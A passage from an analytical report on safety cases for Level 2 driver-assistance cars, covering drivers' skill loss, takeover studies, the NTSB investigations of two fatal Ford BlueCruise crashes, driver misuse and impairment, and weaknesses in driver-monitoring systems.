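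An experiment with learners supports part of this worry. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 60 people, mostly university students, practise either racing or parallel parking in a simulator. Everyone drove unaided at the start and end of a session lasting about an hour. In between, some practised alone, some with a controller that blended their inputs with an expert's, and others with an experimental controller that guided them towards situations where they had the most to learn. The experimental controller improved unaided skill by up to seven times as much as ordinary blending did. The researchers suggest that assisted learners can mistake the controller's good results for their own.

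People who practised alone improved their lap times the most, but they had about twice as many collisions as those with the experimental controller. An hour of simulated racing is very different from learning to drive, and most Level 2 features take over the steering instead of blending their inputs with the driver's. The experiment shows that assistance can keep people from developing a skill, but it does not show that experienced drivers lose one.

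### How a true competence claim becomes false

The competence claim is usually easiest to support when the car is new. In the earlier example, a supervisor responded too late to 2% of failures and wrongly to 5% of the rest, for a miss probability of 6.9%. If the share of wrong responses rises to 15% over two years and the car itself doesn't change, the miss probability becomes 2% + 98% × 15%, or 16.7%. The car would then have about 2.4 times as many harmful failures per mile.

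Owners might get better at intervening in the first few months, as they learn how the car behaves, and get worse once they intervene less. A test at the dealership would not detect either change. A software update that removes the most common failures also removes the practice drivers got from handling them, so a manufacturer may need new evidence of drivers' competence after an improvement as well as after a fault.

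### What studies of drivers have measured

Recent data from real roads show that danger can continue after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, recorded with openpilot. This driver assistance software controlled the car in about a third of the clips and logged the factory system in the rest. Excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights left 6,206 takeovers to analyse.

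In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. The researchers calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. They estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts remained unresolved after five seconds.

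A driver can brake hard enough to avoid a collision while the time to collision is still falling, so this doesn't mean that 78.5% of the drivers braked badly. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is four seconds. By Wang and Zhou's derivation, that time begins to rise only when the car's deceleration, relative to the vehicle ahead, exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. Here that is 2.5 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared will avoid the collision, but the time to collision will keep falling for about the first second. The study also didn't compare these drivers with people driving by hand in the same situations, or track whether anyone's takeovers got worse over the months.

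Reaction time alone is a poor measure of a driver's competence in taking over. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, and in 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 40% of those 323, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. Because a driver who reacts promptly can still brake too gently, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study, measures the quality of a takeover separately from its speed.

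There is some evidence that recent practice matters more than years of experience. *Highly automated driving*, a study of the mental abilities behind successful takeovers, found that annual mileage was the only measure of experience that predicted success in a critical takeover. Neither age nor years with a licence had a significant effect. This fits the idea that drivers need practice to maintain their skill, but people who drive a lot may differ from other drivers in other ways. Mileage could also become a worse measure of practice as automation does more of the driving.

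Some drivers report losing skill. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australians whose cars had at least three assistance features. Some felt they had become worse at basic tasks, though the examples mostly involved parking sensors and reversing cameras. One man said his wife could no longer reverse park properly in a loan car without a camera. Tesla users interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* described fear and discomfort when they drove by hand, including one who used to be comfortable driving unaided. Neither study tested the participants' driving, so they may have lost confidence without losing ability, or the reverse.

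Very few studies follow ordinary drivers for long enough to show whether using Level 2 automation erodes their driving skill. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviewed 59 studies of Level 2 automation and found that many involved a single drive or only brief use. It called for long-term research into whether prolonged use leads to "skill fading". Some field studies last longer but measure other things. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) studied the workload of 30 drivers who used Level 2 cars for several weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks and recorded distraction and hands-free driving.

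Short simulator sessions can't show whether drivers lose skill through long-term use of automation. Someone who takes over clumsily after half an hour of automated driving has probably lost track of the surrounding traffic, not forgotten how to drive. Bainbridge described plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver can similarly regain awareness of the traffic by watching the road for a while, but rebuilding a lost skill takes practice. A single session doesn't separate the two problems, and the driver knows that no real crash is possible.

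Manufacturers could investigate this with records from their own cars. Wang and Zhou's work shows that logs can capture braking, steering and the gap ahead throughout a takeover. A manufacturer could compare the same owners' takeovers in their first and twenty-fourth months. It would have to match the situations carefully, because the later takeovers will be harder if updates remove the easy failures.

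### What airlines learned about pilots

Researchers have studied skill loss for longer in aviation than in driving. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five manoeuvres was below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate. If drivers overestimate their skill in the same way, a manufacturer can't rely on them to notice when it declines.

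Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off, and found more mixed results. According to Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots' instrument scanning and hand control remained strong, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The researchers suggested that pilots may keep these mental skills if they stay actively engaged while the automation flies.

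*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) was less reassuring about hand control. When 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand, recent practice predicted their fine control better than total flying experience did. The two results may be compatible, since a pilot can remain competent overall while losing some precision, and a sample of 16 can easily miss a moderate loss.

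Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press article, reports that 30% of pilots at one large airline applied excessive, back-and-forth rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This resembles Bainbridge's swinging process. Without figures from before those pilots relied on automation, it isn't clear whether they had ever done better.

Findings about pilots apply only partly to drivers. Pilots train and requalify throughout their careers, so drivers could lose more skill. But many owners still drive by hand every day on roads where their automation doesn't work, which is more practice than a long-haul pilot gets. The pilot studies are still a reason to test what drivers notice and decide, as well as how they steer. An owner might still steer smoothly but be slower to predict that a van is about to pull out.

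### Wrong interventions and the Texas crash

A driver can respond too late to correct the automation's mistake, or respond wrongly and create a new danger. Cars differ in how they treat the driver's inputs. Wang and Zhou note that braking commonly switches off the automated speed control, while pressing the accelerator may switch it off or only override it. A driver who changes cars may therefore find that a familiar movement has a different effect.

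A driver who overrides the automation can cause a fatal crash. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas, with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver pressed the accelerator to 100%, which overrode the automation. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and hit a house, killing a person inside. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

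The driver's reasons remain unclear. He told police that he had passed out, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Tesla's head of AI wrote that the accelerator was still down after the crash, and police reported that the driver was not drunk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The NTSB's preliminary report, released on 15 July, leaves the probable cause open, although The Next Web presented it as a finding that the driver caused the crash. The report does not mention loss of skill, and the public evidence gives no reason to blame loss of skill for the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating separately, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame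 in crash* (2026).

Whatever the explanation, the crash exposes a gap in the arithmetic of supervision. The formula counts failures of the automation that the supervisor doesn't correct. It leaves out harm that a supervisor causes while the automation is working properly. A fuller version is:

harmful events per mile = automation failure rate × miss probability + rate of harmful interventions when nothing was wrong

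Better automation reduces the last term only if the car can also limit what the driver does. For example, the car could block full acceleration towards a dead end on a 30 mph street. But pressing the accelerator is sometimes the right correction, such as when the car brakes for no reason on a motorway, so the manufacturer would have to show that the limit doesn't prevent interventions drivers need to make.

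### Whether more practice would help

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A car could similarly require some manual driving each week before the automation becomes available. Drivers would practise driving by hand, but an easy stretch of empty motorway would do little to prepare them for an emergency. They would also get hardly any practice at taking over from the automation. Deliberately introducing failures on public roads to provide that practice would be dangerous, and Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

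Halldale reports that some pilots avoid practicing manual flying because they fear triggering alerts in the airline's flight data monitoring. Drivers might likewise avoid driving manually if an insurer scored only their manual driving.

Refresher sessions in a simulator could cover the failures that owners almost never encounter. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator could teach a system's basic behaviour, but that teaching fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. A phone app could therefore teach owners what a failure looks like but not how hard to turn the wheel. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* cites simulator experiments by Payre in which training improved ordinary drivers'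 ability to recover manual control.

Getting owners to attend a training course may be harder than designing one. Most drivers receive little if any training in partial automation, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), a project on how to encourage them to take it. A manufacturer could lock the feature for owners who skip the course, much as an airline can ground a pilot who skips a session, but that would disable something the customer had paid for.

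A limit on continuous use, such as an hour at a time, would break up long periods of passive watching. It would also add handovers, so the car should schedule them for quiet stretches of road. Drivers may learn to satisfy the limit with as little effort as possible. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study of how people adapt to the safeguards in partial automation, drivers learned to answer attention alerts faster while spending more time looking away from the road. There is also no good evidence on how much manual driving a limit would have to require to preserve drivers' skill.

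One objection to all of these remedies is that people make mistakes when they drive by hand, so less manual driving means fewer chances to make them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver has 2 crashes per million miles by hand and 1 per million when supervising automation. If the automation drives 80% of the miles, the overall rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 per million. Loss of skill would have to raise both rates by two-thirds to bring the overall rate back to 2 per million. But if the supervised rate were 1.8, the overall rate would be 1.84, and a rise of about 9% in both rates would cancel the benefit. The objection therefore depends on evidence that supervised cars crash much less often than ordinary ones.

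The same arithmetic applies to compulsory manual driving. With the first set of numbers, cutting the automated share from 80% to 70% raises the overall rate from 1.2 to 1.3 crashes per million miles. The extra practice would have to reduce crashes by about 8% to offset this increase. Simulator practice doesn't reduce the automated share, so it is easier to justify, at least for owners who would do it.

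## Misuse through overreliance, distraction and impairment

Even a driver who understands the car's automation and stays in practice at taking over may not be watching the road when the automation fails. Some drivers read a screen or use a phone, and some drive after drinking. These habits mainly undermine the safety case's claim that the driver is paying attention, and a manufacturer can predict all of them.

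### What counts as misuse

The usual vocabulary comes from *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*, which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley published in 1997. They define use as the voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, for example by not monitoring it. Disuse is relying on it too little, like a driver who turns off emergency braking after a few false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without enough regard for how this affects the people who have to work with the machine.

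ISO 21448 is an international standard on hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car is broken. According to Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025), in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, it defines misuse as any use that the manufacturer did not intend. Misuse is foreseeable if someone who knows the system's design and how drivers behave could anticipate it. It doesn't have to be deliberate, so a driver who misreads a dashboard icon is misusing the system, as is one who watches a film.

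The standard also separates direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can make the car behave dangerously, for example when a driver uses a motorway feature on a city street. Indirect misuse leaves the driver less able to control the situation, or makes a crash more severe, without causing the car's error. Distraction and fatigue, which raise the miss probability, are indirect misuse.

### From a misuse scenario to a countermeasure

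Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, worked through an example of the analysis that the standard recommends. Their simulated car was more capable than a Level 2 car, since its driver could do other things until it asked for help. The steps are as follows:

1. Describe the intended function. The car drives itself along a two-lane, one-way highway, changes lanes, and asks the driver to take over when it reaches a limit.
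2. Predict how the driver could go wrong, using prompts such as "recognition" and "judgement". The driver may not recognise that the car needs help, or may misjudge the correction.
3. Choose conditions in which the error would matter. In clear daylight and light traffic, the lane markings disappear while the car is changing lanes, and its camera can't find the edge of the lane.
4. Trace the error to a hazard. The driver takes over late, or steers too much or too little, and the car leaves its lane.
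5. Design a countermeasure. The car gives a visual and audible warning, then asks the driver to take over about two seconds later. If the driver doesn't respond, it tries to stop safely at the roadside.
6. Test whether the countermeasure works and whether it introduces new hazards.

Patel and Jung ran 50 trials on a simulator with a gaming steering wheel and pedals, and the car left its lane in 28 of them. They classed a takeover as late if it came more than 1.77 seconds after the request, but taking over sooner did not always keep the car in its lane. In one trial, the driver took over after 1.16 seconds, turned the wheel by about 32 degrees and left the lane. In another, the driver took over after 2.27 seconds and stayed in the lane.

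These trials can't show whether the warnings helped, because they weren't compared with trials without warnings. The roadside stop also has a weakness, since a car that requested help because it couldn't detect its lane must then stay in that lane while slowing down. An analyst who noticed this would have to go back to the fifth step.

For a Level 2 car, the analyst can't assume that the car will prompt the driver to take over. In a basic scenario, the driver looks at a screen, the car doesn't react to a stopped vehicle, and neither brakes. This happened in San Antonio in February 2024, and something very similar happened in Philadelphia eight days later.

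### The San Antonio crash

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two fatal crashes. Each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in the mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways.

At 9:48 pm on 24 February, the first Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. Neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away.

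The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. A driver braking fairly hard, at 0.7 g, would need about 270 feet to stop, leaving about nine seconds to notice the Honda and react. Drivers find it hard to tell at night that a distant car is stationary, and few expect one on a quiet motorway. But a woman driving ahead of the Ford, without cruise control, saw the Honda in time to change lanes.

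The Ford's 44-year-old driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. He looked at the screen for four of the last five seconds before the crash, with three glances at the road lasting 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car had told him to watch the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. NTSB estimates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although he later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

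He may have believed this. None of those last glances at the screen exceeded two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for tasks on in-car devices, but his glances at the road were too short to be much use. NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people viewed driving scenes briefly and missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. A driver supervising good automation is in a similar position, because hazards that need a response are rare.

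NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the Ford's driver relied too much on the automation, became distracted, probably by the navigation display, and did not respond. The Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have been due to its driver's drinking. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 g/dL, nearly four times the legal limit in Texas.

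### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 am on 3 March, another Mach-E entered a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius and a passing car. Both stopped drivers died. One had been standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it.

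Again, neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away. The Ford's sensors first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. The system's confidence was 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

The driver, a 23-year-old woman, told police she had been drinking. NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal standard of 0.08. A hospital had measured 0.126 g/dL in her serum about three and a half hours after the crash. NTSB divided this by 1.2 to estimate the level in whole blood, 0.105 g/dL, then added the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL per hour. She had also used cannabis, though the test couldn't show how recently or how much it affected her.

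Two seconds before impact, a camera in the car photographed the driver with her eyes open, holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators couldn't examine the phone for other activity. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using it. The car recorded her as looking at the road because the phone was in the same line of sight.

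Investigators calculated that the Elantra would have been visible from at least 524 feet away with an unobstructed view, which is about five seconds at 71 mph or 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. She probably had less time because a car ahead of her had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before, although the swerve was also a warning.

Speeding and impairment make each other worse. Suppose an alert driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, an impaired driver takes 3, and both then brake at 0.7 g. From 71 mph, the alert driver stops in about 400 feet and the impaired driver in about 550 feet, which is too far. From 45 mph, even the impaired driver stops in about 300 feet.

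The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly together with cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speed contributed, as did the way Ford had integrated its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise.

### How distraction changes with experience

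The San Antonio driver had bought his Ford new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so he was used to the car. Studies suggest that people become more distracted as they get used to automation. In 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week trial in which 20 volunteers borrowed cars with different levels of assistance. After a month, those with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance.

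A 2019 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety compared experienced owners with drivers new to the technology. The owners were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with their systems on as with them off, but the new users were more attentive with the systems on. This result is consistent with automation complacency, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Warnings don't necessarily reverse this. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, cited by NTSB, drivers using a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. The system may matter as much as the driver. According to NTSB, Reagan and colleagues found in 2025 that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a manufacturer's later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier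 ones.

Investigators disagree about whether experience contributed to the death of Walter Huang in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. He was playing a game on his phone when his Tesla Model X, which was on Autopilot, hit a damaged crash cushion. CIEHF's *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a critique by the UK's professional institute for human factors, notes that his hands had been off the wheel for about a third of the time since he switched Autopilot on. The car had given him two visual alerts and one audible one earlier in the trip. He knew that Autopilot had had trouble at that spot before.

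NTSB found that distraction was a probable cause of Huang's crash and that his familiarity with the car was not a factor. CIEHF disputes both findings. It argues that distraction means a momentary diversion from a main task, whereas Huang had stopped paying attention to the road altogether. It also argues that he probably trusted Autopilot too much, even after the earlier trouble, because he knew it well and it had handled his commute so far.

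CIEHF's second argument is persuasive, and NTSB's own later work supports it. In its 2026 report, NTSB ruled out the San Antonio driver's experience as a factor, but it also explained that drivers learn through use to trust the car on quiet, straight roads and may then stop paying attention. These statements are compatible only if "experience" means knowing how the system works. For the claim about driver attention, thousands of miles without trouble are a reason to expect more distraction.

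### The settings Ford left to its drivers

Ford let Mach-E drivers switch off automatic emergency braking after starting the car and still use BlueCruise. The braking system came back on the next time they started the car. It was on in both crashes, so this design choice didn't cause either of them. However, it let a driver combine disuse of emergency braking with misuse of BlueCruise, removing the feature that might brake when nobody was watching the road.

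The car also had a feature that read speed limits from signs and maps and adjusted the cruising speed to match. Drivers could use BlueCruise with this feature off, or set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. NTSB inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was going more than 20 mph over the limit. Even if it had been on, the driver could have set it to allow 65 mph in the 45 mph zone.

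Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because it might mistake a bridge or sign for a vehicle and brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual did not specifically say this. Emergency braking could in principle work up to the car's top speed, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the system to recognise a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. Yet drivers could use BlueCruise at up to 80 mph hands-free and 113 mph with hands on the wheel.

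Lower speeds would give both the driver and the braking system a better chance of avoiding a collision or reducing its severity. NTSB calculated that a car braking at 1 g can stop from 62 mph in 146 feet, but that a car braking from 74 mph over the same distance would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study of US crashes cited by NTSB, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. These injury risks would not have applied to the two men in Philadelphia, who were outside their cars.

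The NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding according to what the system can handle and how complex the road is. The first change seems easy to justify. The second involves a trade-off, because drivers may get annoyed and switch the automation off if the car doesn't keep up with traffic. The restriction could also fail if the car has the wrong speed limit. Ford's map gave 55 mph for the Philadelphia work zone, although the NTSB thought the camera should have been able to read the 45 mph signs.

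### Driving home drunk

Some people expect automation to compensate for their impairment when they drive drunk. In January 2018, the California Highway Patrol found a man passed out in a Tesla on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, with a blood alcohol level more than twice the legal limit. He explained that he had set the car to Autopilot. NTSB could not interview the Philadelphia driver, so it is not known whether she had planned to rely on BlueCruise to get home.

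Impairment makes a supervisor more likely to respond too late or wrongly. If a drunk supervisor responded too late to 20% of failures and wrongly to 20% of the rest, the miss probability would be 36%, about five times the 6.9% in the earlier example.

A drunk driver might be safer with automation than without it, because the car would at least hold its lane. But automation could also lead people to drive when they would otherwise have taken a taxi. If, to use invented numbers, it cut the risk of each drunk journey by 40% but led people to make more than two-thirds more of these journeys, total harm would rise. There is little direct evidence on how many people would drive drunk because their car has automation, so a manufacturer can't assume that it reduces total harm.

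The Mach-E could do little to stop impaired or drowsy drivers because Ford designed its driver-facing camera to detect only distraction. A separate feature checked the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it worked only when the driver was steering.

In November 2021, the US Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require all new passenger vehicles to have technology that prevents impaired driving. The final rule was due by November 2024. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000, but it had not proposed a rule when NTSB published its report in March 2026. At that point, NHTSA expected to finish analysing the comments by November 2026 and had given no date for a proposed or final rule.

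NTSB said the delay continued to endanger the public. Crashes involving at least one alcohol-impaired driver killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023, though most of those deaths were presumably unrelated to automation. NTSB urged NHTSA to work out how carmakers could soon introduce existing touch and breath sensors, and not to wait for a standard that might prove unachievable. It also asked how driver monitoring, lane keeping and automatic braking could reduce the risk once a car detects impairment.

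### Whether to blame the driver or the design

Ford puts the responsibility on drivers. After the NTSB's hearing, Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that Ford has also repeatedly said that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and that its driver assistance features don't replace the driver's attention and judgement.

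There are good reasons to hold the drivers responsible. The San Antonio driver knew how BlueCruise worked and ignored the point of two alerts within half a minute. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and driving far above the speed limit, which would have been dangerous in any car. Holding such people responsible may also deter others.

Ford had reason to expect inattention from drivers. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential documents from 2018 and 2019, when Ford was developing BlueCruise. They show that some drivers stopped watching the road or didn't respond to warnings to take over. Jacobs's *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* reports that 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged in an early trial that used General Motors' Super Cruise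 for comparison. Ford says it improved the displays and messages before the launch and has since seen no sign that customers find the technology confusing.

Clearer messages address confusion, but confusion doesn't seem to have caused either 2024 crash. A system can be hazardous even when it works as designed, and ISO 21448 covers such hazards. The NTSB found no mechanical fault in either Ford, but it identified several deficiencies in how Ford had implemented BlueCruise. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, a driver's misuse and a designer's abuse can contribute to the same crash.

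Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its automation is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". A safety case that relies on this condition assumes that drivers will pay attention without giving evidence that they will. A small minority of inattentive drivers could account for most of the automation failures that go unnoticed.

The safety case has to include these drivers, whoever is legally at fault. The three people who died in these crashes weren't using BlueCruise and had no say in how the drivers supervised it. A court can still hold the driver responsible, but a conviction reduces the number of failures that supervisors miss only through any deterrent effect it has.

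A manufacturer can't prevent every kind of misuse, but it can reasonably be expected to estimate how often the common kinds occur, remove settings that make them more dangerous, and show how much risk remains. CIEHF goes further and argues that a partially automated car should not operate at all without a proven, robust way to monitor the driver.

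## Evasion and blind spots of driver monitoring

Both Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia had a camera pointed at the driver, and NTSB found that both had issued alerts in the half-minute before the crash. If a manufacturer uses driver monitoring to support the attention claim, it must show that the system detects dangerous inattention and that the car then responds effectively in time.

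### From sensor to response

A driver monitoring system works in five steps and can fail at any of them:

1. A sensor measures something physical, such as the force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's eyes. Poor light or an obstruction can spoil the measurement.
2. Software uses the measurement to estimate whether the driver is paying attention. The estimate can be wrong even if the measurement is right, because people can look at the road while thinking about something else.
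3. The software compares the estimate with a threshold, such as five seconds of looking away. A lenient threshold lets dangerous lapses through, and a strict one produces alerts for harmless glances.
4. The car alerts the driver with a message, sound or vibration. A message on a screen does little for a driver who is looking elsewhere.
5. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down, stops or locks the driver out of the feature. This may come too late or create a new danger.

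Even a well-designed alert sequence is slow compared with a crash. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), the protocol for its safety ratings, gives top marks to a car that uses two kinds of alert within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging and begins to slow down within 35 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1,000 feet in 10 seconds and two-thirds of a mile in 35. A fatal crash can develop in under 10 seconds, so a car that meets both deadlines could still crash before its first alert.

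When a BlueCruise driver ignores every alert, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines. This leaves a very slow or stationary vehicle in a motorway lane, much like the ones the two Fords hit. That is probably better than continuing at 70 mph with nobody watching, but the safety case must include the risk to the traffic behind.

A monitor may miss a driver who is unintentionally inattentive. Drivers may also gradually learn how much inattention it allows, and a few deliberately defeat it. Better sensors and thresholds help most with unintentional lapses, while a driver determined to evade the monitor will look for whatever it still cannot detect.

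### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

Many cars have inferred attention from steering torque, the twisting force that a driver's hands apply to the wheel. The driver has to move the wheel slightly, so a hand resting on it may not register. The Tesla Model 3s studied in *Finding windows of opportunity* worked this way. When the researchers could see the driver's hands, 52% of the mildest alerts came with at least one hand already on the wheel.

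A steering-torque sensor can also register a distracted driver as attentive, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. A driver can nudge the wheel from time to time while reading a phone, and the sensor doesn't detect where the driver is looking. In its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes, NTSB identified reliance on steering torque as one of the main deficiencies.

Torque sensing can also increase the risk that drivers switch off automated steering by accident, because repeated prompts to push the wheel give them more chances to push too hard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, describes 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off the automated steering without realising it, while cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering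 overrode the system. NHTSA does not report how many of these drivers were responding to a prompt.

Some cars instead use capacitive sensors, which detect touch and should cause fewer false alarms when the driver holds the wheel without moving it. These sensors also don't monitor the driver's eyes.

A camera gives more direct evidence because it tracks the driver's eyes or head, but its precision is limited. Ford's gaze tracking had a maximum error of 4.1 degrees, which the NTSB calculated as 2.6 inches at the lower edge of the windscreen, 36 inches from the driver's eyes. At 300 feet, the same angle covers about 21 feet, nearly the width of two motorway lanes. The camera can therefore show that a driver is looking roughly ahead, but not necessarily at which vehicle.

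Even perfect gaze tracking would not prove that a driver is paying attention. As *Finding windows of opportunity* notes, no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A driver whose mind has wandered may face the road for minutes at a time. Others may see a hazard and wrongly expect the car to deal with it. The NTSB cites a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues on incorrect predictions by drivers with their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel. Such drivers could satisfy both a torque sensor and a camera.

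### Ford's alert logic

Ford's system divided the driver's surroundings into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, instrument panel, central screen and footwells. It counted the driver as attentive only while he or she was looking at the windscreen. In hands-free mode, it worked as follows:

- After 5 seconds of continuously looking elsewhere, the driver received an alert. This was a message and a chime, unless the driver was looking at the instrument panel, in which case it was only a message there.
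- If the driver ignored a message without a chime for 3 seconds, the chime followed.
- If the driver still didn't look up, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration, and then braked.
- A forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset the 5-second timer.

The last rule made the system very lenient. A driver could repeatedly look away for 5 seconds and back at the road for 0.2 seconds without triggering an alert, and so spend about 96% of the time (5 ÷ 5.2) looking away. At 70 mph, the car would travel more than 500 feet between glances at the road and about 20 feet during each one. The system did require a longer look at the road after an alert for looking far from it, such as at the floor, but Ford told the NTSB that such cases were atypical.

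Few people would keep up that exact rhythm, but the San Antonio driver did something similar. He glanced briefly at the road three times in the last five seconds before impact, and each glance reset the timer. The system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. In a photograph its camera took two seconds before impact, his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. That frame might only show a blink, but the sequence of glances is hard to reconcile with the system's rating.

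After a crash blamed on inattention, Koopman suggests asking whether the monitor detected the inattention and whether its alert made the car reduce the risk. In the San Antonio crash, the monitor detected the driver's two long glances away but not the pattern of short ones that followed. The alerts did not make the car slow down either, because Ford reserved braking for drivers who kept ignoring them. Koopman would have the car drive more cautiously as soon as the monitor detects inattention and return to normal once the driver is attentive.

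The Philadelphia crash exposed a different blind spot. In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested a parked Mach-E with a driver of similar height to the one in the crash. When he looked at a phone in his line of sight to the road, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera faced him from the steering column, so it could not detect objects between him and the windscreen. The test involved one person in a stationary car, so it cannot show how often drivers look at phones in this position.

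In letters sent in April 2026, NTSB (2026) recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring in its new vehicles and that NHTSA require similar capabilities in all new cars with Level 2 features. The recommended systems would warn drivers about short glances away that add up over a prolonged period, and would distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone or other object in the same direction. They would also use more than one kind of alert from the start, at intervals that minimize the time spent looking away.

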